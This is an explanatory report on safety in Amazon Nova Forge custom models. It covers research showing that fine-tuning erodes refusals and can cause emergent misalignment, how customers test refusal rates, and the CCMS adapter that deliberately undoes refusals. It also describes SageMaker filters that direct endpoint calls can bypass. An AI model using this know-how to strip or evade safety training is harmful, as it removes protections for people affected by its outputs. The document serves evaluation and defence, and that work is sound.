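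Another approach is to remove risky training examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues score each example by how much more it pushes the weights in the danger direction than in a safe one. They report that the scores carry over between models, so a customer might be able to score its data on an open-weight model before using Forge. Roh and colleagues cut harmful compliance to nearly zero by training only on recordings unlike harmful content. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt, a separate method, also cut it to nearly zero. Filtering text has worked less well. When Guo and colleagues trained a model on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, it still answered 53% of harmful requests, compared with 76% for random examples.

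*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) changes the training method instead. On a few safety examples, the model learns to match all the word probabilities of a well-aligned reference model rather than just copying the right answer. With ten safety examples, the model's harmfulness score was 4.6, compared with 31.5 when trained with the ordinary loss. AWS's unnamed adaptation method could be similar.

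Repairing a model afterwards often takes little data. The ten-example result is one case. In another, OpenAI's team used 200 harmless examples to fully reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Repair was harder with images, where about 2,000 harmless examples only lowered Gulati and Raval's score from 70.7 to 40.8. A customer that keeps updating its model may also have to repeat the repair after each update.

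### Teaching an early checkpoint to refuse

Most of this research starts with a model that already refuses harmful requests. The closest experiment to training an early checkpoint is in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026). The experiment used LLaMA3.1-Alpaca, whose name suggests a base model that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. After training on 600 safety examples, 2.75% of the model's answers on the validation set were unsafe, compared with 1% after 1,000 examples and 0.7% after 1,800. The model also refused 11 to 13% of the harmless requests.

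About a thousand good examples may therefore be enough to teach a small model to refuse. That is several times the 150 RAI examples in a 20,000-example run with Amazon's Nova 2 text recipe, and the experiment did not mix its examples with customer data, which could have weakened their effect.

Making the refusals last is harder. Guo and colleagues gave Llama extra safety training until it answered none of their harmful requests. After further training on 100 harmless examples, the version given 256 extra safety examples answered 85.7% of the harmful requests, and the version given about 10,000 answered 59.6%. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) built refusals into a base Llama-2-7B. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, their paper on this work, suggests that safety training can also fail when later training data closely resembles the safety data.

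One advantage of starting early is that the customer can include safety data in continued pre-training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares models that learned to reflect on safety only in post-training with models that also learned to in pre-training. Fine-tuning quickly erased the habit in the first group, but the second group retained it better.

Timing within pre-training matters too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, adding refusals and rewritten harmful text at different points. After later fine-tuning on school mathematics, the models first trained on this data about 20% of the way through pre-training were safest under standard text generation. A Forge customer can't follow that schedule, because the earliest Nova 2 Lite checkpoint comes after initial pre-training has finished.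 But the results support putting RAI data into both continued pre-training and fine-tuning.

### How far the results apply to Nova

None of these experiments trained a Nova model, and even AWS's researchers used Qwen. Amazon keeps Nova's weights closed, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements of layers and gradients on Nova. Many of the models tested are small, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models are as fragile.

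Nova is still unlikely to be immune to these effects. Harmless fine-tuning has weakened refusals in models from several developers, including the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, and emergent misalignment appeared in GPT-4o. The size of the effect is much less certain because it varies widely with the model, learning rate and data, and Amazon's undisclosed method may reduce it. Customers should expect that fine-tuning FINAL could weaken its refusals, but shouldn't treat these percentages as a forecast for Nova.

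Outside testers with a Forge subscription could train a custom model and test whether its safety training survived, without needing the weights. Published tests of this kind are hard to find, and coverage of the launch dealt mainly with cost and capability. VentureBeat, for example, reported AWS's assurance that custom models would keep foundational skills such as following instructions, but its only mention of safety was the phrase "responsible AI toolkits".

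## Testing, moderating and monitoring a custom model

Nobody can predict how much a given training run will weaken a model's refusals, so the customer has to measure it. Amazon supplies a benchmark called `strong_reject`, which runs as a SageMaker job and tests how often the custom model rejects harmful requests. According to AWS's *Evaluating your SageMaker AI-trained model*, the results show the refusal rate relative to the base model and whether the difference is statistically significant.

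### Comparing the custom model with the base model

A custom model's refusal rate should be compared with the standard model's on the same prompts, because the rate depends heavily on the prompts. In AWS's *Teaching models to forget*, the standard Nova 2 Lite refused 98% of red-team prompts (prompts that testers write to provoke bad behaviour) but only 52% of prompts about fairness. A custom model that refuses 90% of the red-team prompts has therefore clearly got worse, even though one that refuses half of the fairness prompts may not have.

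A customer that started from an early checkpoint should also compare its model with FINAL. The early checkpoint had no trained refusals, so almost any result would look like progress compared with it.

Suppose a customer sends the same 500 harmful prompts to FINAL and to its custom model. FINAL complies with 10 of them (2%) and the custom model with 25 (5%), a rise of 3 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is:

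√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ 1.16 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 3, from about 0.7 to 5.3 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, but the true rise could be less than one point or more than five. With only 100 prompts and the same rates, the interval would run from about −2 to 8 points, and the customer couldn't tell whether anything had changed.

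This formula treats the two sets of answers as separate samples. Because both models saw the same prompts, the customer can get a more precise estimate by comparing the answers prompt by prompt. If the custom model complied with the same 10 prompts as FINAL plus 15 more, the interval narrows to about 1.5 to 4.5.

The customer still has to read the 15 new answers, because they might contain nothing worse than swearing, or one might explain how to make a weapon. Amazon's `strong_reject` benchmark doesn't save the model's individual responses, so the customer needs to run its own prompts with the `gen_qa` task, which saves every response. The built-in `gen_qa` scores mostly measure how closely a response matches a reference answer, which is a poor way to detect refusals because two refusals may share few words. Customers can write their own scoring function instead, but AWS supports this only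 for text. `strong_reject` is also text-only, so it would miss a model that misbehaves mainly when given images, as Gulati and Raval's did.

Test settings should match those of the live product. AWS's evaluation leaves Nova 2 Lite's reasoning mode off by default, and its sample settings make the model give its most likely answer every time. A live product that allows more randomness may give a harmful answer on the third attempt, so it makes sense to sample several responses per prompt.

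A model that has only been through continued pre-training can't be tested on the benchmark, because it continues text instead of answering. AWS tells customers to test it with unfinished sentences such as "The capital of France is" and to read a single token of output. This checks knowledge but not refusals, so a customer that puts RAI data into continued pre-training will find out whether it helped only after fine-tuning.

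### Harmless requests and the customer's own use

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful prompts, so the customer also needs to test it with harmless requests that sound risky, chosen to suit the business. According to AWS's *Responsible use*, Amazon's guidelines for the first Nova models include moderating content that promotes trade in alcohol, so a wine merchant should check that its assistant will recommend wine.

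For businesses that run into refusals, AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* recommends measuring how often the model completes the task, which subjects it refuses, how good its answers are and whether small changes in wording alter the outcome. An average refusal rate won't show, for example, that the model answers a nurse's question in one phrasing and refuses it in another.

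The customer then has to test the whole application on data like its own. For a bank's assistant, the test data could include account records and documents that contain hidden instructions. If the model contributes to consequential decisions, AWS also requires appropriate human oversight.

The SageMaker evaluation runs offline, so the customer should repeat the harmful prompts on the deployed service. If the model complies with 25 prompts offline but only 5 harmful answers reach the user, something in the service stopped the other 20. This makes the application safer than the model alone, but only where those controls run.

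### What customers can relax with CCMS

Nova's runtime controls moderate responses by default, which can get in the way of legitimate work. A security firm may need sample phishing emails for staff training, for example. CCMS lets approved customers relax the controls in four categories:

- **Safety:** dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances
- **Sensitive content:** profanity, nudity and bullying
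- **Fairness:** bias and cultural considerations
- **Security:** cybercrime, malware and malicious content

Customers can't choose freely which controls to relax. The AWS user guide lists three options: security alone; safety, sensitive content and fairness together; or all four. A film studio that only wants its model to summarize scripts containing swearing would also have to relax the controls on weapons. AWS keeps some controls on in every configuration, including those that protect children and privacy.

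CCMS also changes the model itself, not just the moderation of its responses. AWS gives the customer a LoRA adapter trained to undo refusals in the approved categories. It then adjusts the output moderation to match. AWS published refusal rates for Nova 2 Lite before and after this change:

| Test prompts | Refused by the standard model | Refused with the adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red team | 98.1% | 47% |
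| Safety | 86.5% | 32.8% |
| Security | 91.6% | 45.7% |
| Sensitive content | 79.0% | 33.6% |
| Fairness | 51.8% | 23.8% |

Scores for following instructions, mathematics and code each fell by less than two points. AWS presents the lower refusal rates as a reduction in unnecessary refusals, but doesn't say how many of the prompts were legitimate requests. The red-team result is the hardest to interpret, because AWS doesn't describe those prompts. AWS says the adapted model behaves identically to the standard one outside the approved categories, but gives no figures. A customer with approval for security content should therefore test this claim by asking the model about weapons and drugs.

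Customers apply for CCMS through their AWS account manager, who can tell them whether their business qualifies. Neither the user guide nor the launch notice, AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), gives criteria beyond an "approved business use case". The guide limits CCMS to Nova Lite 1.0 and Pro 1.0 on Bedrock's on-demand service in Northern Virginia. Nova 2 Lite isn't listed, even though AWS used it for the published tests, so anyone building on that model should ask whether CCMS is available before relying on it.

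This approval process controls less than it seems to, because customers need approval only for Amazon's ready-made adapter and the relaxed output moderation on Bedrock. AWS directs customers who want to experiment with the same kind of training to its ordinary SageMaker recipes, and a Forge subscriber can start from a checkpoint that was never trained to refuse.

### Reddit's moderation model

Reddit needs a model that can process abuse, threats and spam all day. In a conference talk, Reddit engineer Rosa Català described how the company built one. Kazuya published an automatically generated transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

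Reddit began with supervised fine-tuning, moving from simple moderation cases to complex ones. It reported that precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, rose by 26 percentage points, and that recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the model catches, rose by 16%. Reddit then went back to a pre-trained checkpoint, mixed its own data with Amazon's, and reported 25% fewer missed threats.

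These gains are hard to judge without the underlying rates. Missing 25% fewer threats could mean that misses fell from 40% of harmful posts to 30%, or from 4% to 3%. Català also gave no comparison with the FINAL checkpoint trained on the same Reddit data, so the gains may not be due to the early checkpoint.

The model outputs a classification with a measure of its uncertainty, which Reddit uses to decide what its human reviewers should look at first. Weak refusals do little harm in that role, as with the insurer that sorts letters. It is more useful to count missed threats and wrongly flagged posts in each community, since an insult in one forum may be a joke in another. It isn't clear whether Reddit uses CCMS, and it may not need to, since output moderation is unlikely to block a label such as "harassment".

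The risk would come from reusing the model for other tasks. Català talked about moving on to user recommendations and ad ranking, and Reddit's chief technology officer says on AWS's product page that the company wants to try Forge in other areas. If Reddit ever let the same model write replies to users, the model's moderation results would provide almost no evidence about whether those replies were safe.

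### Whether the same controls apply on SageMaker

Customers can run a custom model on Bedrock or, since February 2026, on SageMaker Inference, where they choose the machines and manage the capacity themselves. According to AWS's *SageMaker Inference*, this second option supports only models with fully retrained weights or with a LoRA adapter merged into their weights.

Amazon's output moderation clearly applies to at least some custom models on Bedrock, because AWS adjusts it for each CCMS customer. It is unclear whether it also applies on SageMaker. An Amazon speaker at the same session as Català promised custom models "the same runtime controls" as Nova, but he didn't name a service, and SageMaker hosting for these models didn't exist yet. AWS's list of features for that hosting includes scaling, streaming and monitoring, but not moderation.

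Two details suggest that some filtering may happen. AWS's *API Reference* lists "content_filter" among the reasons a response can end, although AWS could have copied that from a common API format. AWS also warns that it may bill customers for jobs that fail because a response breached AWS's terms. Because neither detail commits AWS to moderating responses, a customer should treat a SageMaker endpoint as unmoderated unless AWS confirms otherwise in writing, and test it accordingly.

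AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that look for harmful content in prompts and responses and assign each finding a type of harm and a level of confidence. AWS uses the results to spot repeated violations. No person reviews the prompts or responses, and SageMaker doesn't store them. If AWS finds a likely violation, it may ask the customer to explain, and it may suspend a customer that can't or won't comply.

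AWS says only that it "may" run these classifiers on Forge models, and it publishes no error rates for them. The system also seems designed to catch customers who break AWS's rules, so it can stop a persistent abuser without necessarily keeping a single harmful answer from reaching a user.

Child sexual abuse material is an exception. If SageMaker detects this material in an uploaded image, it blocks the request, and AWS may report the material to the authorities. This is right for most customers, but a moderation platform that has to find such images needs a separate process because it can't rely on its custom model to classify them.

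### Adding filters and keeping watch

A customer can put its own filter in front of a SageMaker endpoint. AWS's *Implementing safety guardrails for applications using Amazon SageMaker* describes two options. The first is Bedrock Guardrails, a configurable filtering service that can check text from models hosted outside Bedrock. The second is a separate model such as Llama Guard 3, which labels text as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm and supports eight languages. Either filter should check the user's request before it reaches the model and the response before it reaches the user.

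AWS's sample code for Guardrails marks the model's response as `INPUT` in the second check. A developer who copies it should change that to `OUTPUT`, or the service will apply the rules meant for users' requests. Both checks run in the customer's application, so anyone with permission to call the endpoint directly can bypass them. Only the application should have that permission.

Monitoring is mostly the customer's job too. SageMaker connects to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, which can send alerts. But SageMaker keeps no prompts or responses, so the customer needs its own records to investigate complaints, with suitable protection for users' privacy. The customer should also track how often the model refuses and how often the filter intervenes. A sudden change in either could mean that users have found a way around the safeguards or that an update has gone wrong. After every update,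 the customer should rerun the original 500 prompts and keep the previous model ready to switch back to.

### Whether the weights can leave AWS

AWS can suspend a customer's hosting, but this protects others only if the customer can't run the model elsewhere. The documentation suggests that the customer can't. Trained checkpoints go into what AWS calls an "escrow" bucket, and a note in its sample code describes the storage as owned by Amazon. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock inference* likewise has customers deploy from a "managed" bucket. AWS promises on its product page that custom models "stay in your own AWS account", which sounds like a privacy assurance but is also consistent with a model that can't be exported. None of this is a stated ban on downloads, but AWS documents no way to run a custom Nova model outside its services.

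Amazon has no such control over Ergo, whose weights anyone can download. It can't monitor for abuse or switch the model off on someone else's hardware, so it would have to learn of a breach of its acceptable use policy some other way. Forge gives customers a less guarded starting point than a finished model, but Amazon keeps more control over what they do with the result than it has with Ergo.

### Who decides that a model is safe enough

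AWS calls safety a "shared responsibility". In its Forge user guide, AWS leaves the customer to test the whole application on representative data and to decide whether the results meet the customer's own expectations of safety and fairness. AWS sets no minimum score, and the guide contains no instruction to share results with AWS before deployment.

There are good reasons to leave much of this to customers. Reddit, for example, knows better than Amazon what harassment looks like in its communities. To do a detailed review, Amazon would also need access to data that customers use Forge partly to keep private.

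But the customer has a commercial interest in releasing the model, and a bad model may harm people who have no dealings with the customer. The customer also knows less than Amazon about the RAI data and the undisclosed adaptation method.

It would be better for customers to judge whether a model suits its purpose and for Amazon to enforce a minimum standard for the most serious harms. Amazon hosts every custom model, so it could test each one before deployment with a fixed set of prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse, without seeing the customer's training data. Security firms and moderation platforms would need exceptions, but Amazon already makes such decisions for CCMS.

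Amazon's 2025 Frontier Model Safety Framework doesn't clearly fill this gap. In it, Amazon commits to testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build biological weapons, before deploying them. These commitments concern models that Amazon itself develops. The Forge guide refers customers to AWS's acceptable use policy, responsible AI policy, responsible use guide and service terms, but not to the framework.

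In the European Union, a customer may also take on a model provider's legal duties. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't determine or estimate that figure, the usual threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². This fallback threshold is higher if the EU classes the original model as a systemic risk.

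A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. By this estimate, a hypothetical model with 30 billion active parameters would reach the lower threshold at about 185 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on a few thousand contracts would fall far below it. But AWS recommends its pre-trained checkpoints to customers with more than 100 billion tokens, and some of them could exceed the threshold. They would then have to document their changes and the data they added, so customers who might exceed it should get legal advice before training starts.
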